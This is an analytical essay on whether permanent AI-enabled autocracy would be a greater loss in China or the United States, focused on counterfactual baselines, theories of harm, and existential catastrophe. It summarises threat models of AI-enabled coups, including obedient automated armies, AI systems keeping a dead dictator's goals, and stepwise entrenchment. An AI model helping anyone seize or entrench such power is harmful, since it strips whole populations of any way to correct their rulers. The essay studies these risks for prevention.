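# Counterfactual baselines for comparing permanent AI autocracy in China and the United States

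## What is being compared, and why does the answer need a baseline?

A permanent AI autocracy is rule by one person or a small group that advanced AI protects so well that no revolt, election, coup or succession can end it. No country has one today. Some researchers who study the long-run effects of AI think it could make one possible, and they worry most about powerful states, above all China and the United States, which lead in AI.

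China and the United States would reach permanent AI autocracy in different ways. In China, the Communist Party already governs without competitive elections, so the change would be that its rule became permanent. In the United States, a small group would first have to replace the elected government and then make its own rule permanent. Entrenchment is the event or process by which a regime, whether old or new, becomes permanent.

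Whether China or the United States would lose more under permanent AI autocracy depends on the baseline, which is what would have happened in each country otherwise. People often leave this baseline unstated. It could be the country's present institutions, the future it could reasonably expect, or the best future within its reach, and the choice can change which country loses more.

The comparison also assumes entrenchment in both countries and leaves aside where it is more likely. The probability may well be low. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, made a rough estimate that stable totalitarianism has a below 1% chance of occurring over roughly the next century, and stressed how uncertain the number was. Stable totalitarianism here means a totalitarian regime that lasts for millennia or longer. Someone choosing which danger to work on would need to multiply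 each country's probability by the size of the loss. What follows considers only the size of the loss, so a reader can think American entrenchment very improbable and still hold that it would be worse than Chinese entrenchment.

### How AI could make a regime permanent

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that every ruler so far, even a dictator, has needed soldiers to use force, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast AXRP, Davidson gave the example of a military coup in Ghana, after which discontent spread so widely through society that the officers handed power back to a more democratic government.

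Refusal can also spread quickly inside an army. Davidson drew on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* treats a coup as a contest over expectations. Soldiers may dislike a regime and still enforce its orders because each expects the others to do so. Plotters win by changing that expectation, for instance by capturing a radio station and announcing a victory that nobody contradicts. An autocracy can therefore look solid until shortly before it falls. This tactic would not work on machines built to obey one person, because their obedience would not depend on expectations about what others will do.

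The core of the case for permanence is that AI could make a ruler less dependent on other people. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders to which trained professionals would be more likely to object. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of mass surveillance. Forethought adds that strikes lose their force once AI systems can do the strikers' jobs, and that a ruler could eventually replace even the supporters who helped them seize power.

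The remaining threats to a dictatorship are the dictator's death and foreign enemies. Totalitarian regimes have ended through war, resistance or a failed succession, according to 80,000 Hours, and the Nazis lasted only 12 years. A dictator with advanced AI might avoid the succession problem by leaving an AI system in control of the army and surveillance, with instructions to keep pursuing the same goals. Digital error correction could keep those goals from drifting. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* raises the possibility that defence will have a lasting advantage over offence, in which case whoever has power at the start could keep it against outside attack.

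Several political scientists doubt that AI favours rulers this much. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Rory Truex asked the China scholars Jennifer Pan and Molly Roberts about this, and both expected citizens to adapt and to use the same tools against the state. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) raises a more specific objection about systems that predict who is dangerous. Such a system needs a threshold for raising the alarm. A low threshold flags innocent people and causes anger, but raising it lets more real opponents go undetected. Because dissidents are rare, even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that it is right 99% of the time and that one citizen in ten thousand is a threat. Among a million people, it would find 99 of the 100 threats but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only one alarm in a hundred would be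 correct. The paper's main example is China's zero-covid policy, which the government abruptly relaxed in December 2022 after nationwide protests and mounting economic strain.

The arithmetic is right, but how much false alarms matter politically depends on how much the ruler needs the people wrongly flagged. Protest and economic strain put pressure on a state that relied on its population to work and keep order. A ruler with automated soldiers and workers could tolerate far more false alarms and anger. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that better surveillance alone could make a regime permanent, but a weaker reason to doubt that full automation, which no state has yet, could do so.

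### The loss formula

The basic calculation is a subtraction:

loss per head = value of the baseline − value of the endpoint

The endpoint is life under the entrenched regime. "Value" covers whatever matters in the life of an average resident, such as safety, prosperity, freedom and a say in how the country is run. People disagree about how to weigh these, but the subtraction works the same way for any weights.

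In an invented example, two countries fall under equally bad permanent regimes, and life under either is worth 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. Without entrenchment, life would have been worth 70 in the first country and 25 in the second. The first country therefore loses 60 points per person and the second loses 15, even though their residents end up in the same condition. The difference comes entirely from the baselines. If the second country had been heading for reforms that would have raised its baseline to 70, its loss would also be 60.

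When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked how bad coups are, Davidson said that one in the United States would be "very, very bad" because the country has democracy and checks and balances, so it would lose a lot. He said past coups mostly began from much worse systems of government and "so they have been less bad", though often still extremely bad.

Davidson was talking about coups in general, before the conversation turned to AI, and was not comparing America with China. The remark uses the current US system as its baseline. That is a fair shortcut for an ordinary coup, since most juntas end and the country loses some years of the institutions it had. A permanent regime also takes away everything the country would have become afterwards, and present institutions are only a rough guide to that.

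The other change is that the Chinese case involves no coup. Few if any institutions would disappear when the party's rule became permanent, but China could still end up worse than it is today. In an earlier essay that Truex quotes, Amodei points out that autocracies still need people to carry out their orders, and that "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". Automation would remove that limit in both countries. Chinese residents could therefore lose something even when the baseline is the present system, though on most views less per person than Americans would.

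### Why first answers differ

Total loss is the loss per head multiplied by the number of residents, so China's larger population does not by itself make it the greater loss, though that is a common reaction. China has about 1.4 billion residents and the United States has 343 million, a ratio of roughly four to one. The Chinese total is therefore larger whenever the Chinese loss per head is more than about a quarter of the American one. The invented figures above are almost exactly at that threshold. Sixty points for each of 343 million people comes to 20.6 billion, and 15 points for each of 1.4 billion comes to 21 billion.

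There is precedent for counting people rather than countries. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual survey of the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, gives more prominence to population-weighted averages, on the grounds that democracy is rule by the people and it matters how many of them enjoy it. In its data, the world's level of democracy in 2025 was back to that of 1995 if each country counts equally, but to that of 1978 if each person does.

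Others start from Davidson's point about how much there is to lose, and conclude that autocracy would be worse in the United States. This is a judgement about the average resident, and it can be true alongside the judgement about totals. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two camps arises because they have different quantities in mind.

Some people see little difference between the two cases. They think that once someone commands an army that cannot refuse orders, the country's former constitution hardly matters. A common reply is that America has more safeguards. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an online essay, lists voters, a free press, the judiciary and nonprofits among them. Those safeguards might well stop an attempt at entrenchment. But an attempt that succeeds has already got past them, so they raise the value of the American baseline but do little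 to improve the autocracy that follows.

Even if the endpoints are equal, the losses can differ, as the example with 60 and 15 points shows. But the losses per head are nearly equal if the endpoint is bad enough. If life under both regimes is scored at −1,000, as it might be under a regime of mass torture, the losses per head are 1,070 and 1,025. The gap between the baselines is still 45 points, but that is only a few percent of either loss, so population determines which country's total loss is larger. How much weight present institutions deserve therefore depends partly on how terrible one expects the entrenched regime to be.

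### What the Liberal Democracy Index measures

Judging how much a country has to lose requires a measure of what it has. The usual measure is V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and has two components. Nord and colleagues describe the electoral component as covering the quality of elections, individual rights, and freedom of expression, the media and association. The liberal component covers civil liberties, the rule of law, checks on the executive, and the independence of the legislature and the courts.

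Experts supply most of the underlying judgements. According to Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data*, V-Dem relies on an average of five experts per topic in each country, many of them nationals or residents. They answer specific questions, for instance about election fraud, and rate hypothetical countries so that a statistical model can adjust for differences in how harshly they score. V-Dem found one consistent bias in its checks, which is that experts tend to be stricter about their own country.

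The same data also sort countries into four regime types:

- In a closed autocracy, citizens cannot choose the chief executive or the legislature through multiparty elections.
- An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections, but without enough freedom of speech or association to make them free and fair.
- An electoral democracy has multiparty elections that are free and fair.
- A liberal democracy adds equality before the law, protection of individual and minority rights, and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive.

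Nord and colleagues classify China as a closed autocracy and the United States as an electoral democracy, which lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025. These labels are coarse. Our World in Data notes that Zambia went from electoral autocracy to electoral democracy when its score rose only slightly, from 0.49 to just above the 0.5 threshold.

A more serious weakness for the loss formula is that the index has a floor. China's score is already among the lowest in the world and close to zero, so it cannot fall much further, however brutal the regime becomes. Using the index to measure value would therefore show almost no loss in China by construction. The index also covers only political institutions, and much of what an entrenched regime could do to its residents lies outside them.

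A yearly score also doesn't show how long a regime will last. A country that scores 0.1 for a decade and then democratises has the same score during that decade as a country that scores 0.1 forever. The loss from permanence comes after that decade, and estimating it requires knowing or guessing how the country would otherwise have changed.

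## Against what should the loss be measured?

Estimating how a country would have changed without an entrenched regime is hard, and it is worth doing only if that future is the right thing to compare the regime with. Someone could reasonably object that American courts and elections exist, while a democratic China is a forecast, and it may seem odd to measure losing the first on the same scale as never getting the second. The loss could be measured against at least four standards.

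| Standard | Point of comparison | Result per head, if both regimes are equally bad |
|---|---|---|
| Before against after (status-quo baseline) | The country's institutions just before entrenchment, assumed to continue | Larger loss in the United States |
| With against without (expected-future baseline) | The average of the futures the country might have had, weighted by probability | Depends on forecasts; the gap narrows if China was likely to improve or the United States to decline |
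| Actual against best attainable (best-attainable baseline) | The best future the country could have reached, however unlikely | Equal, if both countries could have become equally good |
| Fixed standard of decent government | A level of security, freedom and political voice that is the same for everyone | Equal shortfall |

The fixed standard uses no baseline. It subtracts the endpoint from the same number in every country, so if the two regimes are equally bad, their total shortfalls differ only because of population.

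The choice between the status-quo and expected-future baselines matters when a country would otherwise have changed, because the two then give different estimates of the loss. For a country that would have stayed as it is, they give the same estimate.

### Three accounts of harm

In a smaller version of this problem, philosophers disagree about what to compare a person's condition with when deciding whether she has been harmed. Suppose a patient with a painful illness is about to recover when a doctor gives her a drug that keeps her ill for another year. Her health stays at 30 out of 100, where it was before the drug. Without the drug it would have risen to 80 within days, so she has lost a year of good health even though her condition never got worse.

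*A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh 2022) discusses a case of this kind and sets out the main accounts of harm. On the temporal account, a person suffers harm if she is worse off than she was before. On the counterfactual comparative account, she suffers harm if an event leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. On the non-comparative account, she suffers harm if she is badly off, regardless of what came before or what else might have happened. These accounts correspond, in order, to the status-quo baseline, the expected-future baseline and the fixed standard. None corresponds to the best-attainable baseline, since an account based on it would imply that nearly everyone suffers harm nearly all the time. That baseline has more support in discussions of existential catastrophe, where the concern is often lost potential.

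The temporal account is attractive because it fits a distinction people often make between losing something and not getting it. Unruh points out that people can generally claim compensation for losing welfare, but generally not for missing out on a benefit. The drugged patient is the obvious problem for the account. Unruh, who defends a version of it, replies that the patient is still worse off than before she fell ill, and that the doctor has made this harm more severe by prolonging it. That seems right for an illness, but the reply applies poorly to China, where nearly everyone was born after the Communist Party took power in 1949 and has no earlier period of democratic government to look back on.

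Another reply is that the patient's prospects are part of her present condition. Before the drug she was about to recover, and now she is not. Likewise, the current chance of reform would be part of Chinese residents' present condition. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, objects with a case in which a third person stops Harry just as he is about to save somebody. If the victim is worse off only because Harry would have saved her, the comparison is with what would have happened, and the temporal account is no longer distinct from the counterfactual one. By the same reasoning, a status-quo baseline that includes China's chances of reform and America's chances of decline is really an expected-future baseline.

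*Harm* (Hanna 2015) gives the counterfactual account a precise form. An event harms a person overall if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur than she is as a result of it. The closest world is, roughly, the one most like ours apart from the missing event. This account gives the right result for the drugged patient. It also gives the right result in the reverse case, in which a doctor can only slow a terminal decline. The patient ends up worse off than before the treatment but better off than she would have been without it, and nobody thinks the treatment harmed her.

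The usual objection to the counterfactual account is that it treats missed benefits as harms. In an example that Unruh takes from the philosopher Duncan Purves, Batman intends to give Robin a set of golf clubs, tries them out and decides to keep them. Robin is worse off than he would have been if Batman hadn't tried the clubs, but it is strange to say that he has been harmed. A critic could likewise say that if China never develops democratic institutions, its people miss a benefit rather than suffer a harm. Ben Bradley, whose 2012 paper *Doing Away with Harm* is a standard reference in this debate, summarised the account's advantages but still rejected it, as Hanna acknowledges.

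Some defenders respond that philosophers usually give harm too large a part in ethics. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that Neil Feit's version of this response, the most elaborate one, fails. Something like Feit's attitude is still sensible for comparing China and the United States, because the question is how much residents lose, and that can have an answer even if the missing institutions don't count as a harm.

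A newer objection is more worrying for comparisons of whole countries. Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, holds that counterfactual accounts get most standard cases wrong, according to the abstract of *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). In most such cases, Wingårdh argues, it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off without the harm. If there is no fact about what would have happened to one person, there is surely none about what China would have been like in 2150. But the expected-future baseline needs only probabilities for the possible outcomes, and these can be reasonable even when there is no fact about which outcome would have occurred.

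One argument for the non-comparative account uses the example of someone born with a painful condition who has never been better off. On the temporal account she suffers no harm, however bad the pain, and Unruh regards this as a deeper problem than the case of the drugged patient. An argument against the non-comparative account uses the example of a professor with a very high IQ who takes a drug that lowers it by a few points. She is still very intelligent, so on this account nothing bad has happened to her. A fixed standard of government has the same problem, because it leaves out any part of an American decline that occurs above the standard.

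A non-comparative account of harm also has to say what the standard is. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, suggests on the non-comparativist's behalf that one could list the components of a good life and give each its own acceptability threshold. Separate thresholds matter here because automation could make the subjects of an AI autocracy rich. Shiffrin observes that a billionaire's broken leg is a harm even if he stays far above any overall minimum. By the same reasoning, a wealthy population that can neither criticise nor remove its rulers could do well overall but still fall below the threshold for political freedom.

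Shiffrin holds that a harm is a condition that clashes severely with a person's will or is very remote from it. Rabenberg replies that a man too depressed to want anything is still harmed when someone breaks his arm. This objection has some force for AI autocracy, because a regime that shaped its subjects' wishes thoroughly enough would not clash with their will. The fixed standard should therefore not depend entirely on whether people object.

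### People who are not yet born

All of these accounts concern a particular person, but most people who would live under a permanent regime do not exist yet. Someone born in Ohio sixty years after autocracy became entrenched in the United States would never have had a free vote, so on the temporal account she would have lost no more than someone born in Sichuan under the Chinese regime.

The counterfactual account also faces what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Over decades, a different government would lead to different couples having different children, so without entrenchment she would probably never have existed. That makes it hard to say that entrenchment left her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

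The loss formula avoids this problem by comparing the average resident in one future with the average resident in another, whoever they are. Some philosophers would deny that such a comparison between populations measures a loss *to* anybody, but something like it seems unavoidable for a regime that lasts for centuries. It also removes much of the intuitive appeal of the status-quo baseline, which comes from thinking of people who had a democracy and lost it, because those people will all be dead after a lifetime.

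### One baseline or several?

Unruh settles on a hybrid account, in which a person suffers harm if she is in a bad state or if her well-being is lower than it was before. Americans alive when an autocracy became entrenched could suffer both kinds of harm, while Chinese residents who were already badly off would mainly suffer the harm of being in a bad state.

No single total can capture both how far people's welfare falls and the level it ends at, so adding the two together is a poor way to compare the countries. In an example from Unruh, Ann's welfare falls from 15 to 5, while Bob's has always been −5. Adding Ann's change of −10 to her final level of 5 gives −5. Bob's total is also −5, since his welfare hasn't changed. By this measure they are equally harmed, even though Ann's life is still good and Bob's is bad. Much of the disagreement about China and America seems to be between people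 looking at the fall and people looking at the level.

Others doubt that there is one correct baseline. The philosopher Alastair Norcross thinks an act is only ever better or worse for someone than a named alternative, a position Eggleston criticises in *Some Acts Really Harm*. In *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme keeps the notion of harm but makes the relevant alternatives depend on the question being asked.

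A court deciding what a group of plotters owes the citizens it disenfranchised has good reason to look at what those citizens had before. Someone with a limited budget for preventing entrenchment wants to know each country's expected future if prevention succeeds. Asking whether a permanent AI autocracy would be a greater loss in China or the United States is closer to the budget question, so the expected future is the better baseline unless existing institutions deserve some extra weight merely because they exist.

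### Does destroying count for more than preventing?

The most developed argument for extra weight comes from G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher who late in life defended what he called small-c conservatism. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) describes it as a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something of greater value could replace it. People already think this way about those they love. McPherson's *Existential Conservatism* explains the idea using friendship. A friend is irreplaceable, and meeting somebody with slightly better qualities is no reason to swap. Cohen thought that valuable things in general deserve some loyalty of this kind. He also thought that people need particular things to belong to, and that wanting to reshape everything to suit ourselves is repugnant.

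American democracy looks like a good candidate for such loyalty. It is a particular set of institutions with a long history, and many people feel it is theirs. A future Chinese democracy might be just as good or better, but nobody has lived in it.

Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, expresses the bias as a bonus. If an existing thing has value x, it gets an additional Δ(x), and something better with value y should replace it only if y − x > Δ(x). The bonus fits easily into the loss formula:

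loss per head = value of the baseline − value of the endpoint + Δ

Δ is the bonus on whatever valuable institutions the entrenchment destroys. It would be large in the United States and small in China, where most institutions would survive, but nobody knows how large. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry 2007) quotes a draft in which Cohen warns readers not to expect any view on how much weight the truth in conservatism should have against other truths.

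There are several reasons to think Δ should be modest. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that many of Cohen's cases can be explained more simply if historical significance is itself valuable. If so, the baseline already includes the value of a long democratic tradition, and adding Δ as a separate bonus would count that value twice.

According to McPherson, Cohen also excluded matters of justice from the argument because he thought that political conservatives end up conserving injustice. Political rights are clearly a matter of justice, so the reason to protect them is that people are entitled to them. This reason applies equally to people who have never had them.

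Bader suggests that if existing good things deserve a bias in their favour, existing bad things may deserve a bias against them. This is meant as an objection to Cohen, since such a bias would sometimes justify replacing a bad thing with a worse one. But someone who accepts the symmetry would have to add a penalty in China's case, where entrenchment would make an existing system of repression permanent.

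The bonus may also fade with time. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) traces the bias to people's attachment to what is already part of their lives and the pain of breaking that attachment. On this account, there is reason to conserve something, and to restore it soon after it is lost, but that reason gradually fades. That seems plausible, and it means that the bonus covers only a few decades of a loss that could last for centuries. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) offers a justification that depends less on anyone's feelings. Some things are worth caring about for their own sake, and survival is good for them. This works for people, and maybe for works of art, but it is a stretch to say that survival is good for an electoral system apart from the good it does for voters.

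An older kind of conservatism rests on a claim about knowledge instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tradition, with Aristotle as a possible precursor, that treats experience over generations as the main source of political knowledge. Imagined institutions, unlike existing ones, have no record, so forecasts of a successful Chinese democracy deserve some suspicion. That is a good point, but the expected-future baseline can already account for it by giving such forecasts a lower probability.

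### Taking away and failing to benefit

A different argument appeals to the claims of people who already have political rights. An American citizen has a legal right to vote and has made plans expecting to keep it. Plotters who take away her vote violate that right, and she can demand it back. A Chinese resident whose country never becomes democratic has no such legal right to recover.

I̶t is unclear how far this goes, since legal rights are not the only kind.

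If all adults have a moral right to a say in their government, then people in China have that right and their government is already violating it. Entrenching autocracy would then begin a wrong in the United States and make an existing wrong permanent in China. It isn't obvious that beginning one is worse.

The more general idea is that taking something away is worse than failing to provide it. Unruh uses two cases to distinguish harm from a missed benefit. In one, Ann stops an ambulance on its way to Bob, who is in pain. In the other, she stops a driver who is about to deliver Bob's Christmas present. Bob's condition doesn't get worse in either case, but stopping the ambulance plausibly harms him because he stays badly off for longer, while stopping the present only deprives him of a benefit.

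Chinese reform is clearly an ambulance for a person imprisoned for something she wrote, but it may be closer to a Christmas present for a prosperous engineer with little interest in politics. Most of what reform might bring lies between the two, and how people classify it depends on where they set the fixed standard of decent government. Losing even a present matters, since Unruh accepts that actively blocking a benefit can be objectionable in a way that simply not giving one is not. Entrenchment is active in this sense, because it prevents reforms that other people would have carried out.

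Shiffrin's view supports the status-quo baseline less than one might expect. She holds that preventing and relieving harm matters more than providing, protecting or maintaining benefits. She allows that there may be stronger reasons to preserve a benefit someone already has than to provide a new one, perhaps because the person identifies with it, but she treats this distinction as secondary to the one between harms and benefits. Applied to governments, her view would give less weight to America's fall from excellent to adequate institutions than to the relief of serious repression in China. The rest of the American fall, from adequate to terrible, would count in full.

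### The reversal test

People may also favour existing institutions out of bias. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The researchers offered everyone six combinations of price and reliability. In the high-reliability group, 60.2% chose the service they already had and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the low-reliability group, 58.3% chose the service they already had and 5.8% chose the other group's more reliable one. Citizens of two political systems could likewise each prefer their own, so their attachment is weak evidence of how good the systems are.

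Bostrom and Ord's test for status quo bias came out of a debate about using technology to raise human intelligence. Many people thought the overall consequences would be bad. Bostrom and Ord ask them to consider lowering intelligence instead. Most would reject that too, which implies that the present level is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Few points on a scale are local optima, so anyone who thinks the present level is one should be able to explain why. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely cause of their view.

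For China, the relevant scale is how far ordinary people can criticise and replace their rulers. Someone who uses the status-quo baseline thinks that less of this would be bad, and probably also thinks that more would be good. If so, she passes the test as Bostrom and Ord wrote it, because she never claimed that the present level was best.

But she also gives no weight to improvements that a regime prevents. If a step up would be good, a regime that rules it out forever deprives residents of that good. Yet she counts a ten-point fall from today's level in full and ignores a ten-point rise that never comes. To justify this, she would need a reason to treat today's level as special, and she hasn't given one.

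Bostrom and Ord's Double Reversal Test is harder for her to answer. Suppose that life in China is worth 25 on a scale from 0 to 100, and that an emergency is about to lower it to 15. A permanent legal reform worth ten points would keep it at 25, and adopting the reform would clearly be good. Years later the emergency ends, and life is about to improve to 35. Almost nobody would say that the government should repeal the reform to keep life at 25. But then 35 is better than 25, and a regime that prevents the same improvement in ordinary times deprives people of the same ten points.

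The test separates two meanings of "status quo", the present level of something and what happens if nobody intervenes. The difference matters for the United States too, because if the decline that V-Dem recorded there is continuing, keeping institutions at their present level would take some effort. Using that level as a fixed baseline would therefore mean predicting that the decline will stop.

Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good reasons to stay put, and discuss four:

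- Change has transition costs. Democratisation can be violent and disruptive, but these costs are temporary and the loss from entrenchment is permanent.
- Change is risky. Reform in China could end in civil war or a worse dictatorship. This lowers China's expected future, and the expected-future baseline already takes it into account.
- The present level may be the product of adaptation. Evolution has probably given human hearts about the right size, and one could argue that political systems adapt to their societies too. But Bostrom and Ord note that evolution favours reproduction, which is different from well-being. Similarly, regimes survive by holding on to power, which is different from serving residents.
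- On a person-affecting view, there may be no general reason to bring about better lives for people whose existence depends on the choice. This would shrink the Chinese loss, but it would shrink the American loss as well, since most of the Americans who would live under a permanent regime are also unborn.

None of these justifies the status-quo baseline. Bostrom and Ord do say that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, and going from one-party rule to free elections is a very large change. They also consider only consequences and leave open whether some acts are wrong for other reasons, so someone could still hold that wrecking a democracy is a graver wrong than preventing one. That may well be true, but a graver wrong by the plotters doesn't make the residents' loss any larger.

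### The fairness objection

The status-quo baseline also seems unfair. The worse a government treats people today, the smaller their measured loss when its rule becomes permanent, so their present oppression becomes a reason to give their future less weight. A ruler could even reduce the measured loss from entrenchment by cracking down beforehand. If life is worth 25 and the ruler entrenches a regime under which it is worth 10, the loss is 15. If he first lowers it to 12 and entrenches the same regime a year later, the loss from entrenchment is only 2.

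A defender can reply that this is just bookkeeping. The crackdown lowered welfare by 13 points and the entrenchment by 2, so the total loss is still 15, and a point of welfare has the same weight whoever loses it. I think this is a fair reply for an ordinary dictatorship.

The status-quo baseline doesn't work for a permanent autocracy, because the crackdown by itself might have lasted only ten years, and entrenchment turns those ten years into centuries. By assuming that the crackdown would have continued anyway, the baseline attributes nearly all of those centuries to the crackdown instead of to entrenchment.

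The same fault appears when only the timing of entrenchment changes. A country might be about to replace a dictatorship with an elected government that everyone expects to last. Measured against the status quo, the loss is small if entrenchment comes the day before the handover and enormous if it comes a month later, even though people go without the same centuries of elected government either way.

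The expected-future baseline fixes this example, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. It counts the loss of reforms that Chinese residents could have expected. If the party's grip on power makes reform unlikely, their expected loss is small again, and the party is responsible for that too. The best-attainable baseline and the fixed standard largely avoid this problem, but both have drawbacks. The best-attainable baseline counts a future that had one chance in a thousand as much as one that was nearly certain. The fixed standard gives the same shortfall even if the country would have been just as repressive without entrenchment.

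Someone who takes the fairness objection seriously could report the shortfall alongside the expected loss, much as Unruh keeps Bob's low level separate from Ann's fall. Raising the expected loss itself out of sympathy would be a mistake. If China's prospects are poor even without entrenchment, preventing entrenchment would do less for its residents, even if the reasons for those poor prospects are unjust.

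## Which baseline do definitions of existential catastrophe use?

Philosophers who study humanity's long-run future have had to choose between much the same baselines. They use the term "existential catastrophe" for human extinction and for other events about as bad, such as a permanent world dictatorship. Whether an event is bad enough to qualify depends on the baseline.

Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept, counts a risk as existential if it could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of that life's potential to develop well in the future. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, read this as a comparison with the most optimistic future humanity could reach, which is the best-attainable baseline. If much better futures are possible, a regime that permanently kept the world as it is would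 then be an existential catastrophe, even though nothing got worse.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probabilities. This definition compares the world's prospects before and after the event, so it is much closer to the expected-future baseline than to the status-quo one.

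Cotton-Barratt and Ord test the definitions on two cases. In Example A, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, so there is no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and the last humans die. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the worst of the damage was done when the regime took over, because extinction was then only a matter of time. Bostrom's definition also places the catastrophe at the takeover.

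Example B is similar to Example A, except that humanity has a slight chance of escaping. Bostrom's definition doesn't settle whether this is an existential catastrophe. It seems wrong to say it isn't, because people have the same reasons to avoid this regime as the one in A. But if humanity does escape, the loss wasn't permanent, so it would be odd to have called it an existential catastrophe.

Under the expected-value definition, the takeover in Example B is a catastrophe because it removes most of the expected value. If the hope of escape later disappears, that is another catastrophe, because it removes most of what remained. If humanity escapes instead, expected value rises again, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe.

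These two catastrophes can differ greatly in size. Suppose a free world is worth 100, the regime is worth 0 and the chance of escape is 5%. Expected value falls from 100 to 5 at the takeover, and from 5 to 0 when escape becomes impossible. The second loss removes all the remaining expected value, but it is only a nineteenth as large as the first.

### Is potential different from expected value?

Hilary Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that definitions based on potential are equivalent to definitions based on expected value once it is clear what "potential" should mean. She considers three meanings of the term.

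Potential could be defined as the value of the best future still possible. But hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Greaves points out that even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity. She also raises a more practical problem with a case much like Example B, which she calls Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch. A world regime will very probably last until humans die out, but there is about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. The best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, so by this definition no potential has been lost, even though the takeover is clearly the kind of event that the concept of existential catastrophe was meant to cover.

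Potential could also be the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. But people worry about permanent dictatorship because they don't expect humanity to do that, so that assumption leaves out the scenarios the definition is supposed to include.

The remaining option is expected value itself. Greaves says her argument isn't watertight, but the escape-hatch case is hard to answer, and the same reasoning also applies in reverse. If potential meant the best possible future, ending a 1% chance of democracy in China would be as great a loss as ending an established democracy, whereas measured by expected value the loss would be about a hundredth as large.

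### Losses in stages in China and the United States

Cotton-Barratt and Ord were writing about a regime that rules the whole world, but their reasoning about Example B also applies to single countries. On that reasoning, China already went through something like the takeover in 1949, when the Communist Party won power. Political change remained possible but became much harder without the party's consent. Entrenchment would remove the remaining chance of change. In the United States, a group that seized power with an automated army could cause both losses on the same day.

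To put invented numbers on this, suppose that lasting decent government is worth 70 per person and permanent autocracy is worth 10. If p is the probability that a country ends up with lasting decent government, then

expected value per head = 10 + 60p

Suppose p was 50% in China before the party took power and is 25% now. Expected value was 40, is now 25, and would be 10 after entrenchment, so the country has already lost 15 points and would lose another 15. If p is 90% in the United States, expected value there is 64, and a sudden, permanent takeover would lower it by 54 points.

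By 1949, China had been through a Japanese invasion and a civil war, and the Nationalist government was itself authoritarian, so it is hard to say how good the country's prospects were then. They have also improved at times since, probably including when economic reform began in 1978. The comparison with Example B only requires that political change was once more likely than it is today.

An American takeover might also happen in stages. Plotters who still relied on human soldiers could be forced to hand power back, as the officers in Ghana were. Americans would lose most of their expected value at the coup, and the rest some years later, when machines replaced the soldiers.

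### When does the loss begin?

Entrenchment could also happen gradually, without anything like a coup. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that humans could permanently lose their influence without any acute disaster at the start. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a dictator who at first is secure for only ten years. He uses that time to find ways to stay in power for another twenty, during which AI becomes capable enough to keep him there indefinitely, even though each step looked temporary when he took it.

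With expected value, the losses from all the steps add up to the difference between the starting figure and the final one, however many steps there are. The starting date therefore matters a great deal. Here is an invented American example, using the same formula:

| Situation | Probability of lasting decent government | Expected value per head |
|---|---|---|
| Before the process begins | 90% | 64 |
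| One group controls the courts and the running of elections | 60% | 46 |
| It also has an automated police force | 30% | 28 |
| It also has an automated army | 0% | 10 |

The American loss over the whole process is 54 points. Someone who thinks entrenchment happened when the army was automated, and who measures from just before then, will count only 18 of those points. The two countries then look almost equal, since the Chinese figure is 15, but only because the comparison leaves out two thirds of the American loss.

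The same mistake is easier to make in China, where every step would take place inside a party that already governs. Replacing police officers with machines might look like ordinary modernisation. If each step removes only a few points, no single step is large enough to be a catastrophe, even if together they remove everything.

Greaves discusses a definition that can deal with this. It uses objective chances to compare expected value at two dates, and a catastrophe occurs between them if expected value drops by a large enough fraction. If the dates are far enough apart, a slow process counts in full. But the drop also includes the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime. If a war or a pandemic also damaged the country's prospects, an analyst has to separate that damage from the damage done by entrenchment.

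For someone deciding what to prevent, the sensible starting date is today in both countries, because no one can now prevent whatever China lost in 1949. A historian judging how much the party has harmed China should start earlier to include that loss, and will get a larger total.

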